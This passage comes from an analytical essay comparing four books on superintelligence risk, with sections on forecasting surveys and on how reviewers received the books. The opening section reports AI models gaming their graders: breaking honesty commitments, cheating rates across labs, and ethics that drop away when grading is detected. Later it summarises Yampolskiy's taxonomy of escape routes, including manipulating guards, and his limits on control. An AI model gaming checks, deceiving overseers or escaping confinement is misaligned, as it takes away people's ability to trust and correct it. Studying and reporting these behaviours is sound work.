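This differs slightly from wireheading. The rats took over the signal and stopped working, while the models kept doing tasks, often very well, but aimed at whatever the grader would approve. That makes the problem harder to notice. The owner of a wireheaded machine will soon find out that it is useless, but a machine that satisfies its grader looks excellent for as long as the grader is watching and knows what to look for.

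The models don't fit the singularity paradox either. The late version of o3 had the common sense to know what people wanted. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and then broke its promise anyway.

Another difference is how far the habit spreads. Yampolskiy's machine has one reward and pursues it everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, such as helping with a terrorist plot, it was no worse than the ordinary model, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The model seemed to keep its ethics for most purposes and drop them when it detected a chance to score.

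Developers can also reduce the cheating. The security company Gray Swan tested how often current models cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and is not an inevitable result of using rewards. Even at a rate of 0.8%, though, an agent that faced 100 such scenarios in a day would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

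### Forbidden research and robots without rights

Yampolskiy argues in his paper on machine ethics that some AI research is itself unethical. He has no objection to programs that sort mail or check spelling, but he compares research on human-level AI to human cloning and developing chemical weapons. His first reason is that such machines could outdo people at everything, which would make humanity unnecessary "and so subject to extinction". His second is that they might be conscious, in which case experiments on them could cause suffering. He proposes review boards like those that approve medical research, with the power to ban dangerous projects or deny them funding. Work on safety and control would be exempt.

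A species can survive without being useful to anyone, so the step from "unnecessary" to "extinct" needs an argument. Omohundro's drives would supply one, but Yampolskiy does not use them there.

A more practical objection is that a board has to recognise dangerous research in advance. In 2015, a project to predict the next word of a text would probably have looked to a board much like work on a spellchecker, but such research led to the large language models that now do much of the work of AI research. The boards would also have had little influence over private companies, which don't need grants. The exemption for safety work is hard to apply, because a method of making a model do what people want also makes it more useful, as the training on human feedback behind ChatGPT did.

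Yampolskiy answers "a definite 'no'" to the question of whether robots should have rights. He argues that machines should be "inferior by design" and expendable. He says they can't feel pain, or at least engineers could design them not to, so destroying one does it no harm. He also fears that granting any rights would lead to machines getting the vote, and they would soon outnumber human voters because software is easy to copy.

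Yampolskiy's argument about pain is in tension with his case against AI research a page earlier, where he treats machine suffering as a real possibility. He could reconcile the two by saying that engineers should build only machines that certainly can't suffer. But that requires a way to tell which machines those are, and Shanahan and Seth's report on AI consciousness shows how far researchers are from having one.

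The argument about voting is stronger, though it applies only to political rights. Children and dogs can't vote, but the law protects both from cruelty. A society could also ban the torture of conscious machines without letting them vote.

The idea of designing the problem away returned in December 2026, when the Center for AI Safety called for "neutralization", removing from AI systems anything that could be the basis for a claim to rights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #197*, called this "an extremely terrible and mistaken approach". He thinks it would damage the systems' abilities and alignment, and set them against people. He would rather nobody built machines worthy of rights. His criticism also applies to Yampolskiy's view of rights, though he comes close to agreeing with Yampolskiy's view of research.

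### From a challenge to an impossibility

In 2011 Yampolskiy asked researchers to prove that machines were safe. Over the next decade he came to believe that nobody could.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he wrote soon after the book, collects past failures of AI systems and predicts that future ones will become more frequent and more serious. It also explains why he thought ordinary security was no longer a sufficient model. A bank can survive an occasional successful attack, replace the stolen money and repair the weakness. With a superintelligence, a single failure might be final, so the safety mechanism must never fail. But every security system fails eventually, and if both statements are true, his grand challenge has no solution.

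By 2020 he was presenting such limits as proven results. In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, even if they know its final goal. If they could predict its every decision, they could make the same decisions themselves, so it would not be more intelligent than they are. This argument is reasonable, but safety seldom depends on predicting every decision. People can predict that the best chess programs won't move a bishop like a knight, even though they can't foresee the programs' moves, because the rules of the program prevent it. The proof does not settle whether engineers could build comparable constraints into a superintelligence, which is still an open question.

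In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes several kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would be good for them. Safety increases along this list only as the passenger's control declines, and Yampolskiy thinks no point on it offers enough of both.

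The example describes a real trade-off, but people live with similar ones all the time. Patients, for instance, give up some control to their doctors but keep the right to leave. Yampolskiy also argues more formally that a machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but it doesn't make machines dangerous, since a car that ignores a nonsensical instruction harms nobody.

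His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, brings these arguments together. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2024, he compared controlling a superintelligence so that it stays safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison claims too much, because perpetual motion would break a law of physics tested for well over a century, and no such law rules out a machine that stays safe.

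Yampolskiy is right on his central point, that a permanent danger requires permanent protection. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping control each year, it would have a 63% chance of escaping within a century, and over a long enough time its escape would become almost certain. But this assumes the yearly risk never falls. If the risk halved every year, because people and friendly machines kept learning how to reduce it, the total would stay below 2% forever. Yampolskiy has shown that perfect control is probably unattainable, but to justify the near-certain disaster he now expects, he would also have to show that the risk can't fall fast enough to keep the total low.

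Yampolskiy concludes that people should build narrow systems for particular jobs and not build superintelligence. This is consistent with his earlier proposal for review boards. It also depends on preventing superintelligence from being developed, which in 2012 he judged highly unlikely to happen and a short-term solution at best.

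## How the four books frame the problem

Yampolskiy wanted a proof of safety before anyone switched on a superintelligence. The other three authors also wanted people to act before such a machine existed, but none of them asked for a proof. The four authors' answers to five questions compare as follows.

| | Barrat | Chace | Shanahan | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How likely is superintelligence?** | Likely, perhaps within the reader's lifetime | Probable, if we don't go extinct first | Almost inevitable once human-level AI exists | Possible, since physical limits are far off |
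| **How fast would it follow human-level AI?** | Two days in his story | Weeks or months | Perhaps very rapidly | No figure, and many possible obstacles |
| **Where does the danger come from?** | Instrumental goals in an indifferent machine, built in a race | A machine that changes the conditions people need to live, and before that, mass unemployment | A badly designed reward function in a mind unlike ours | Self-improving software that outgrows its safeguards |
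| **What should be done?** | Settle how a machine will treat people before building it | Work on Friendly AI, with a ban as a possible last resort | Think through the scenarios, and design reward functions with great care | Prove each version safe, and confine machines in the meantime |
| **Who should do it?** | AI developers, with the public watching | More and better-funded researchers, after a wide debate | Designers, but also society as a whole | Computer scientists, with review boards over them |

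Barrat, Chace and Shanahan all think superintelligence could follow human-level AI quickly, while Yampolskiy spends much of his chapter on self-improvement listing reasons why it might stall. Shanahan's claim, which Penguin Random House words as "could be very rapid", is weaker than Barrat's figure of two days. The speed affects the rest of the table because a rise that takes days requires every safeguard to be ready beforehand, whereas people can make some of the corrections along the way if it takes twenty years.

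The books differ most on who should act. Barrat does not trust AI's makers to manage it alone, and writes that "a handful of people" should never be able to decide whether a great many others die. Yampolskiy would give the work to specialists. Engineers can't learn from a public debate how to keep a safety mechanism working through a thousand redesigns, but even a perfect proof of safety protects nobody if a rival company ignores it. Barrat writes more about the rivalry between companies, and Yampolskiy writes more about the engineering.

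Goertzel (2015), an AI developer, read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps restricting the work to a small group of government-approved researchers. Among the four books, Yampolskiy's review boards come closest to such regulation. Chace thinks a ban could not work, at least until human-level AI is visibly close.

### The same few sources

Similar conclusions from four authors count as four pieces of evidence only if the authors reached them separately. Suppose a person who examines the case for danger is twice as likely to accept it when it is sound as when it is unsound. If the odds that it is sound start out even, four people who examined it separately and accepted it would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If three of them had only repeated what the fourth told them, the odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%.

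The four books largely repeat ideas from the same few thinkers. Barrat credits most of his ideas to others, above all Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and in his first chapter he quotes Bostrom at length on the mistake of treating superintelligence as just another technology. Chace takes Friendly AI from Yudkowsky and uses Bostrom as his leading pessimist. Yampolskiy borrows Yudkowsky's map of possible minds and Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation". Shanahan's case for superintelligence repeats Good's argument, and he had discussed Bostrom's paperclip machine in print in 2012.

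The endorsements came from the same people. Barrat's endorsers include Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Michael Vassar, who was its president when it was called the Singularity Institute. Seth Baum, writing about Barrat's book for Scientific American, said that the argument had so far been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts".

Authors also choose their subjects. Someone who finds Good's argument unconvincing has little reason to spend two years writing about superintelligence, so most books on the subject will accept the argument even if it is weak.

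The parts the authors worked out themselves are better evidence, and several of them count against a sudden intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy collected the obstacles to self-improvement. Shanahan had argued before his book that making human-level AI faster or more numerous would not be enough to create a truly superior mind. Chace's main addition, the economic singularity, does not require superintelligence.

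### Four kinds of book

All four books deal with a machine that people try to keep under control, but they handle it very differently. The form of each book influenced what its author treated as the problem.

Barrat presents the problem as a prison break. He says his purpose is "to warn you", and a warning works best with a vivid example of what could go wrong. A reporter who thinks extinction is even fairly likely has a good reason to show the worst case, because worrying too little might do readers far more harm than worrying too much. But this reasoning justifies telling the story whether or not it is probable, so the story's vividness is not evidence that it is likely.

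Chace covers the same contest briefly, through his comparison of the Amish and the US Army. He organises his discussion of human-level AI around three questions, which a reader's notes list as whether we can build it, when, and whether it will be safe. He presents optimists and pessimists on each. This kind of survey keeps readers from relying on one author's enthusiasms, but it can give weak and strong views about the same space, and readers new to the subject may not be able to tell them apart.

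Shanahan asks how much freedom the machine ought to have. His book is a philosophical primer, so he can take human-level AI as given and explore what would follow. He spends time on suffering, responsibility and copying, which don't come up in Barrat's account of a captive machine. This approach makes the book less urgent. A reader could finish it with a much better understanding of the choices but no idea whether anyone has to make them soon.

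Yampolskiy sorts the machine's possible escape routes into types, as a security manual would. His contents page lists "social engineering attacks", in which the machine manipulates its guards, alongside attacks on system resources and attacks "beyond current physics". Another chapter, "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It", draws on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that you know a secret without revealing it. The technical question is neat, but an inventor who had just built a superintelligence would probably have more pressing worries than theft. A technical agenda favours problems that can be defined precisely, which aren't always the most important ones.

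### Between Kurzweil and Bostrom

Barrat's publisher marketed his book as the dark side of Kurzweil's vision, and Barrat does accept much of that vision. He agrees that increasingly powerful computers are speeding up AI research, but he disagrees about how it will end. The two differ as much about speed as about temperament. Kurzweil hopes people will merge with the machines, which requires AI to advance fairly slowly. In Penguin's description of Kurzweil's later book, AI still passes human intelligence by the end of this decade and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s. If a machine made that leap in two days, nobody would have time to merge with it.

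Barrat wrote before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and relied on Bostrom's earlier work, while Chace had access to the book. When FiveBooks asked Chace for five recommendations in November 2015, he chose one book by Kurzweil and one by Bostrom for the technological singularity, two more for the economic one, and a novel. The Kurzweil and Bostrom choices fairly reflect his own position, since he shares Kurzweil's hopes for what superintelligence could do but thinks Bostrom's outcome is somewhat more likely.

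Although Shanahan is cautious about dates, he sympathises with Kurzweil's followers. He admits that their views are easy to mock, but says they rest on sensible extrapolation, sound science and a few fairly conservative philosophical assumptions. In passages quoted in a review of his book, he argues that faster science is the best hope for solving problems such as climate change, poverty and dementia, and that it would come from applying "more brilliant minds", which human-level AI could supply. This is more convincing for dementia, where nobody knows the cure, than for poverty, where much of the difficulty is political. On the danger of AI, he follows Bostrom's reasoning about reward, but adds that a machine might be human-like, with motives we could understand.

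Yampolskiy shares Bostrom's view of the danger and is more pessimistic about Kurzweil's solution, merging with machines, because he thinks it might make us lose our humanity. He and Bostrom both examine many proposed remedies, some of which limit what a machine can do while others try to set its goals. Yampolskiy gives unusual attention to limits, including a chapter on confinement, whereas Barrat, Chace and Shanahan mostly discuss the machine's goals.

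### What the authors said about dates

The phrase most often linked with Barrat's timeline, that AI could match human intelligence "in as little as a decade", comes from the publisher's description. In the opening chapter, Barrat gives a wide range, with about a decade at the early end. He says that human-level AI may come within the reader's lifetime, and that some developers expect it in "a little more than a decade". Perkins, reviewing the book for Science News, took him to mean that it would arrive by mid-century, or perhaps within a decade according to some researchers.

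Yampolskiy's publisher was vaguer still, writing in the book's description that many philosophers, futurists and AI researchers expect human-level AI in the next 20 to 200 years, or between about 2035 and 2215. A range that wide is hard to get wrong but little use for planning, because a government would prepare very differently for 2035 than for 2215.

Shanahan chose to leave dates out of his book. In TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, an interview from when Siri and Google Now were the familiar assistants, he put the chance of human-level AI within 30 years at "better than fifty-fifty". Leaving dates out kept the book's arguments from depending on a guess, but it also deprived readers of a well-informed AI researcher's estimate, which would have been useful.

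Chace relied on expert opinion, which ranged from ten years to several centuries, before adding his own guess of the second half of this century. Two surveys show expert opinion at the time, and Barrat helped run one of them.

### The surveys of 2011 to 2013

In 2011 Barrat and Goertzel emailed two questions to attendees of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, AGI-11. It was an odd partnership, because Goertzel ran Novamente, one of the companies Barrat listed as trying to build human-level AI. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 people registered for the conference answered. Nearly half expected human-level AI before 2030, and nearly 90% expected it before 2100. Respondents chose from ranges of years, so the median can only be placed within a range, 2030 to 2049.

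About 85% of them also thought human-level AI would be good for humanity. This is a problem for Barrat, because the people most inclined to support his early dates mostly rejected his conclusion. But the question allowed only "true" or "false", so someone who saw an 80% chance of great benefits and a 20% chance of extinction would probably have ticked "true", even though Barrat would have called that person alarmed. Many respondents complained in their comments about having so few options.

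*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom used in his slides. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of such a machine by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after it (median) | Chance of an existential catastrophe (average) |
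|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

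The overall date, 2040, matches that of the second group, which was the largest and the most willing to reply. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Toby Walsh makes a similar complaint in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, by which he means the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups. Yampolskiy had spoken at the 2011 conference, so he was presumably among the people they invited.

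The groups differ even more about what would happen next. People who went to conferences on general intelligence put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at 90%, and the most cited authors put it at 50%. The two groups of mainstream researchers also gave much lower odds of catastrophe. These results are consistent with the small circle around the four books being more confident than the rest of the field, but they don't show which side was right, and most researchers had spent little time on the question.

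Some doubters refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure.

Respondents in every group doubted that AI would rise very quickly from human level to superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that this would happen within two years was 10%. Barrat's two days and Chace's weeks or months were therefore far shorter than most experts expected, and both writers differed from the experts much more on this than on dates.

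### How the wording changes the answer

The newest large survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025. They questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, ten years after Barrat's book came out. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 24 years after the survey. Barrat's book had said this could take "as little as a decade".

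The same question had produced a forecast of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after ChatGPT appeared. The 2040 forecast from Müller and Bostrom's survey doesn't show that expectations had first moved later, because it was for machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person, a much easier standard than doing every task better than people.

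Grace and colleagues also tested how much the wording affects the answers. They asked half the researchers for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain years. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom had used the first wording. If the second wording would also have doubled the distance in 2013, their date of 2040 would have become about 2067.

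A further question asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answer should have been nearly the same, but the even-chance date was 2116, almost 70 years later. The respondents can't have held these forecasts very firmly if such a small change in the question moved the date so far. Someone writing a book like Chace's today could use the same survey to put mass unemployment in the 2040s or in the next century.

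The researchers in 2023 again gave a median chance of 10% that machines vastly better than people would arrive within two years of human-level AI. They put the chance within 30 years at 60%, down from 75% in the earlier survey. The typical researcher gave about an even chance that a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technology more than tenfold within five years, was broadly right.

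Members of the public expect this sooner than experts do. Walsh also asked when the chance would reach 90%. The median answer was 2109 for AI experts, 2118 for robotics experts and 2060 for non-experts, according to AI Impacts.

### The dates in late 2026

People close to the leading laboratories now give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave an even chance by 2028 on his blog at the end of 2011, before any of the four books appeared, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. He was still comfortable with that forecast in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder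 warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg forecasts what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the intellectual tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His minimal version is close to the machine in Müller and Bostrom's survey, except that his leaves out manual jobs. Forecasters in an AI Futures Project survey used the harder standard of beating people at every intellectual task, and their median forecast was still 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

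These forecasts also have weaknesses. Hassabis and Legg know the technology very well, but they work for a company that gains from high expectations, and Hassabis has said that some of his urgency is meant to make governments pay attention. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress are not a typical sample either. Wording is still a problem too. A reader objected to *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a large expert panel. The organisers had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, but first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress.

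Only the earliest dates forecast at the time of the four books have passed. Barrat's "as little as a decade" ended in October 2023 without human-level AI. Because he wrote "could", his sentence was not strictly false, but his earliest date was at least three years too early. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, and an event with that probability should fail to happen nine times in ten. A straight line from that estimate to their 50% chance by 2040 gives about 19% by the end of 2026, so they would not be surprised that human-level AI has not arrived.

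The remaining dates can only be compared with a guess, so the table uses the end of 2027 as the arrival date for minimal AGI. Legg gives it an even chance of arriving by about then.

| Forecast | Date | Error in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Barrat's publisher, earliest date | 2023 | 4 years too early |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | about 1 year too late |
| Yampolskiy's publisher, earliest date | about 2035 | about 7 years too late |
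| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, even chance | 2040 | 12 years too late |
| Chace | 2050 or later | at least 22 years too late |

Barrat's alarming figure of a decade would then be a better guide than Chace's moderate guess, and the date would fall outside even the 180-year range in Yampolskiy's description. If human-level AI takes until the 2040s instead, the estimates from Müller and Bostrom's respondents will look most accurate. Chace now expects full automation this decade or in the 2030s.

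In September 2026 Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done, according to CNA. Few people in 2015 would have expected this argument.

### Text, products and uneven machines

That argument is possible partly because AI has developed in ways that all four authors gave too little weight, though none ignored them completely.

The first is learning from human writing. Barrat's Busy Child absorbs a large part of humanity's knowledge from the internet, but it uses what it reads as information. Its mind comes from rewriting itself, and Barrat quotes with approval the view that it would have nothing like a human psyche. Chace explains at length how programs learn from huge amounts of data and remarks that more data beats better data, but he is mainly thinking of predicting how large numbers of people behave. Shanahan expects machines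 to learn a model of the world, but he looks to the design of the brain for a way to build a human-like machine.

Of the four authors, Yampolskiy had expectations that were furthest from what happened. He knew that understanding language might require general intelligence, but his chapter on confinement has a section on preventing "information in-leaking", where he treats knowledge of the outside world as something to keep from a dangerous machine. Developers have since given their models as much human writing as they could collect. As a result, the models understand what people want much better than the four authors expected, and can also imitate the worst characters people have written about.

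Other experts of the time did little better. Müller and Bostrom asked them which research approaches would contribute most, allowing several choices. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Language models came from combining the last three, so many experts had picked at least one of the right approaches, but the list did not include learning from text. Among people at the conferences on general intelligence, 46% chose brain emulation, which Shanahan discussed at length, but none of the most cited authors did.

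The second development is commercial release. Barrat and Yampolskiy wrote mainly about a machine in a sealed laboratory, where the great danger is that it escapes. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and sold access to the public while still working on the next version. Plans for confining a machine are little help when its makers earn their money by releasing it.

Chace and Shanahan were better on this point. In Chace's story, Julia lives with a digital assistant all day, and Shanahan wrote about the commercial appeal of a worker who never sleeps. Penguin Random House asks whether Siri or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, is the better model for future AI. Neither author expected that sales of an assistant would pay for much of the work towards human-level AI, or that the public would have years of practice with its faults before AI reached that level. Commercial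 growth is still hard to foresee. When AI Futures Project checked people's forecasts for 2025, the forecasts were about right on test scores but too low on companies' revenue.

Above all, the authors expected machines' abilities to improve fairly evenly. Barrat's imagined AI, the Busy Child, is as clever as a cockroach, then a rat, then an infant. Shanahan begins with a simulated mouse brain and enlarges it. Chace's human-level AI matches people at every mental task, and a machine that fully solved one of Yampolskiy's AI-complete problems could solve them all. In each case, people would know when a machine had reached human level.

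Today's systems can solve hard mathematical problems and still make elementary mistakes in reasoning. Hassabis told an interviewer in April 2026 that they also could not keep learning from experience, according to Tom's Guide. The researchers surveyed in 2023 did not foresee this pattern either. Grace and colleagues report that they expected proving publishable theorems, solving a Millennium Prize problem and wiring a house to be among the tasks that would take AI longest. Three years later, Christiano described mathematics as already automated, while electricians were still employed to wire houses.

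## How reviewers and scholars received the books

The people who publicly praised these four books often knew the authors or worked for the same cause. Their praise may have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of quality because a friend would probably have praised a mediocre book too. Praise from sceptics and criticism from friends are stronger evidence, and Barrat's book received some of both. Shanahan's and Yampolskiy's books each received a few independent reviews, and Chace's received hardly any.

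### Barrat: allies, reviewers and critics

Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, called *Our Final Invention* "a thrilling detective story" and the best book yet on the century's most important problem, in a blurb that Quercus prints with a later edition. Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI before him, compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Barrat writes a good deal about MIRI, a small non-profit that stood to gain if the book alarmed readers.

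Famous supporters helped the book get a hearing, and their support was a good reason to consider its argument, though not to accept it. The columnist Matt Miller assured his readers that the people worried about AI "aren't cranks". As evidence, he named Tallinn, who thought AI more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had founded a centre at Cambridge with Tallinn to study such risks.

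Seth Baum, who reviewed Barrat's book on a Scientific American blog, disclosed that he knew Barrat, had received a free advance copy in the hope of a review, was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, and had done research that the book cites. He praised Barrat's interviews, which he thought gave insight into the people behind AI that was "nowhere else to be found". He welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he considered dangerously optimistic. But he was less sure than Barrat that trouble was coming, and he noted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

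Baum's main complaint was that Barrat's book is "quite weak" on solutions, with only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. East Carolina University's library catalogue lists 16 chapters, so that is about 3% of the book, or eight pages, and none of the chapter titles refers to a solution. Barrat does make one firm recommendation, to settle how a machine will treat people before building it, but that concerns when to solve the problem, not how. Baum himself suggested banning high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, but did not explain how a ban would delay superintelligence.

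There were plenty of proposals for Barrat to report in 2013, though he could reply that none was a solution. Yampolskiy's survey of them had come out the year before, and Barrat, a good interviewer, could have asked their inventors how they were supposed to work. The fault was also common in the field. Brundage found Bostrom's final chapters, on what society should do, lucid but short of concrete suggestions.

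Most short reviews of Barrat's book were favorable. Kirkus Reviews (2013) called it "oddly disturbing" and a thoughtful account of a minority's worries, but added that warnings of future disasters are a hard sell. The New York Journal of Books recommended it to technophiles. Perkins, in Science News, thought it added "a dose of reality" to a subject familiar from science fiction. *Man vs. Machine*, in the Washington Examiner, praised Barrat most for keeping a believable distance from the fantasists.

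Reviews of this length mainly retell a book's argument, and not always accurately. Perkins lists three motives that a self-improving machine would have: efficiency, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Barrat's chapter on them, "Four Basic Drives", also includes creativity. Perkins also writes that a self-aware machine "would not be interested in remaining under human control", which makes its resistance sound like a matter of temperament. Omohundro argued that a machine would resist control because control might stop it reaching its goal.

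Two favourable reviewers had more reason to doubt the book's argument. Ronald Bailey is the science correspondent of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that describes him as a technological optimist. He called the book "terrific" in *Is Skynet inevitable?*, and Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Skynet Is Inevitable* reported that the book had given him a lot to think about. The programmer who reviewed it for Fourmilab had distrusted the phrase "artificial intelligence" since the days of punch cards, and remembered a field full of failed predictions and some confidence men. He still found nothing in the book that invalidated its case.

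Gareth John (2016) responded as a layman in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*. He opened with Barrat's admission that he had once been "drunk with AI's potential" and paired it with a warning that destroying the world may be harder than people have led us to believe.

#### The chess player and the spaceship

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote one of the few reviews that test a step in the argument. It appeared in The New Yorker, and the Oxford Martin School later reproduced it. Marcus thought Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". He thought the "hole" in it was the assumption, taken from Omohundro, that a robot clever enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. He pointed out that machines such as Deep Blue already played superb chess and had never tried to acquire resources.

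Marcus is right about Deep Blue, but it could represent nothing except chess. It could not consider whether a second computer would help it win, so its lack of interest in one isn't evidence about a machine that could. Marcus partly answers his own objection by adding that machines' goals might change as they get smarter. Omohundro's argument doesn't require the goal to change, because a machine can discover more ways of pursuing the same one.

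Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades, while Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long. Marcus considered this difference minor, since in a century nobody would care how long it had taken, only what happened next.

#### Critics who took the subject seriously

The most searching criticism of Barrat's book came from Bayesian Investor, a blog by a stock-market speculator who signs as Peter and has often written about existential risks. Peter thought the book's weakest claim was that a machine might become superintelligent within hours. He said that many people who had worked on human-level AI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He wanted Barrat to discuss a machine that took years, and whether a 1% chance of the first such machine conquering the world would be worth worrying about. Barrat seemed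 to him to be writing only for readers he could persuade that doom was almost certain.

He also complained that Barrat showed too little curiosity about why experts disagree, and treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In Bayesian Investor's experience, a critic who ignores one step of the argument has often already rejected another, so has no need to examine the rest. A favourable review in ProQuest's database inadvertently supports the complaint by quoting Barrat as "convinced" that knowledgeable experts who did not question AI's safety at all "were suffering from delusions". Publishers Weekly made a related complaint about Barrat's second book, which suggests the problem persisted.

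Another of his objections concerns history. When Barrat looks for cases in which an advanced civilisation met a less advanced one, he chooses Europeans arriving in the Americas. Bayesian Investor suggests three others:

- Japan ended centuries of isolation, adopted Western technology and remained independent.
- Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived, but many people alive today carry some of their DNA.
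- The ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, were free-living bacteria. Larger cells absorbed them, and they have flourished there ever since.

These cases show that choosing only the conquest of the Americas as an example decides the conclusion in advance. They don't show that people would do well alongside a superintelligence. Japan could catch up because the Japanese were as intelligent as the visitors, whereas we would be less intelligent than the machine.

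He also doubted that a superintelligence would have to follow its instructions in a foolishly literal way. Its makers could tell it to ask a human arbiter whether it had won a game of chess. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but a machine clever enough to take over the world might easily understand the term. Language models have since proved him right about that, but they have also shown that a model trained on an arbiter's verdicts may learn to please the arbiter instead of playing well.

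Barrat insisted that Google must have a project to build human-level AI, although Peter Norvig, its research director, denied it. Bayesian Investor objected that Barrat had shown only that Google would find such a machine desirable. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but it mattered less than it seemed, because by the time he posted it in February 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, a company founded to build human-level AI.

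Allison Berke compared Barrat with Kurzweil and Bostrom in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article in the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. She described Kurzweil's AI as a helpful savant and Barrat's as "a killing machine" that either seeks domination or destroys the planet's resources without meaning to. Only the unintended destruction matches Barrat's view, since he says repeatedly that the machine would bear us no ill will. Berke thought Kurzweil's and Barrat's books corrected each other, while Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that let both sides discuss the same questions.

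Berke faulted all three authors for neglecting earlier technologies whose dangers people had managed to avoid. Nuclear weapons and space travel prompted predictions of catastrophe, and deliberate cooperation, technical limits and safeguards helped to prevent it. Barrat compares AI with nuclear fission to show how a discovery can go beyond what the public imagines, but he does not use the comparison to ask how the world has so far survived the bomb. That question would have been useful because his book offers few remedies. Berke also thought that small versions of the control problem could already be studied, such as how Siri should answer a suicidal user. Her advice is still useful because companies now face such questions every day.

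### Yampolskiy: a recommendation and a list of complaints

J. Beidler of the University of Scranton rated *Artificial Superintelligence* "Highly recommended" in *CHOICE* in March 2016. He found the book very interesting, admired its references, and thought it should appeal to researchers in AI and in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. *CHOICE* advises academic librarians on what to buy, so many university libraries probably bought the book because of the rating.

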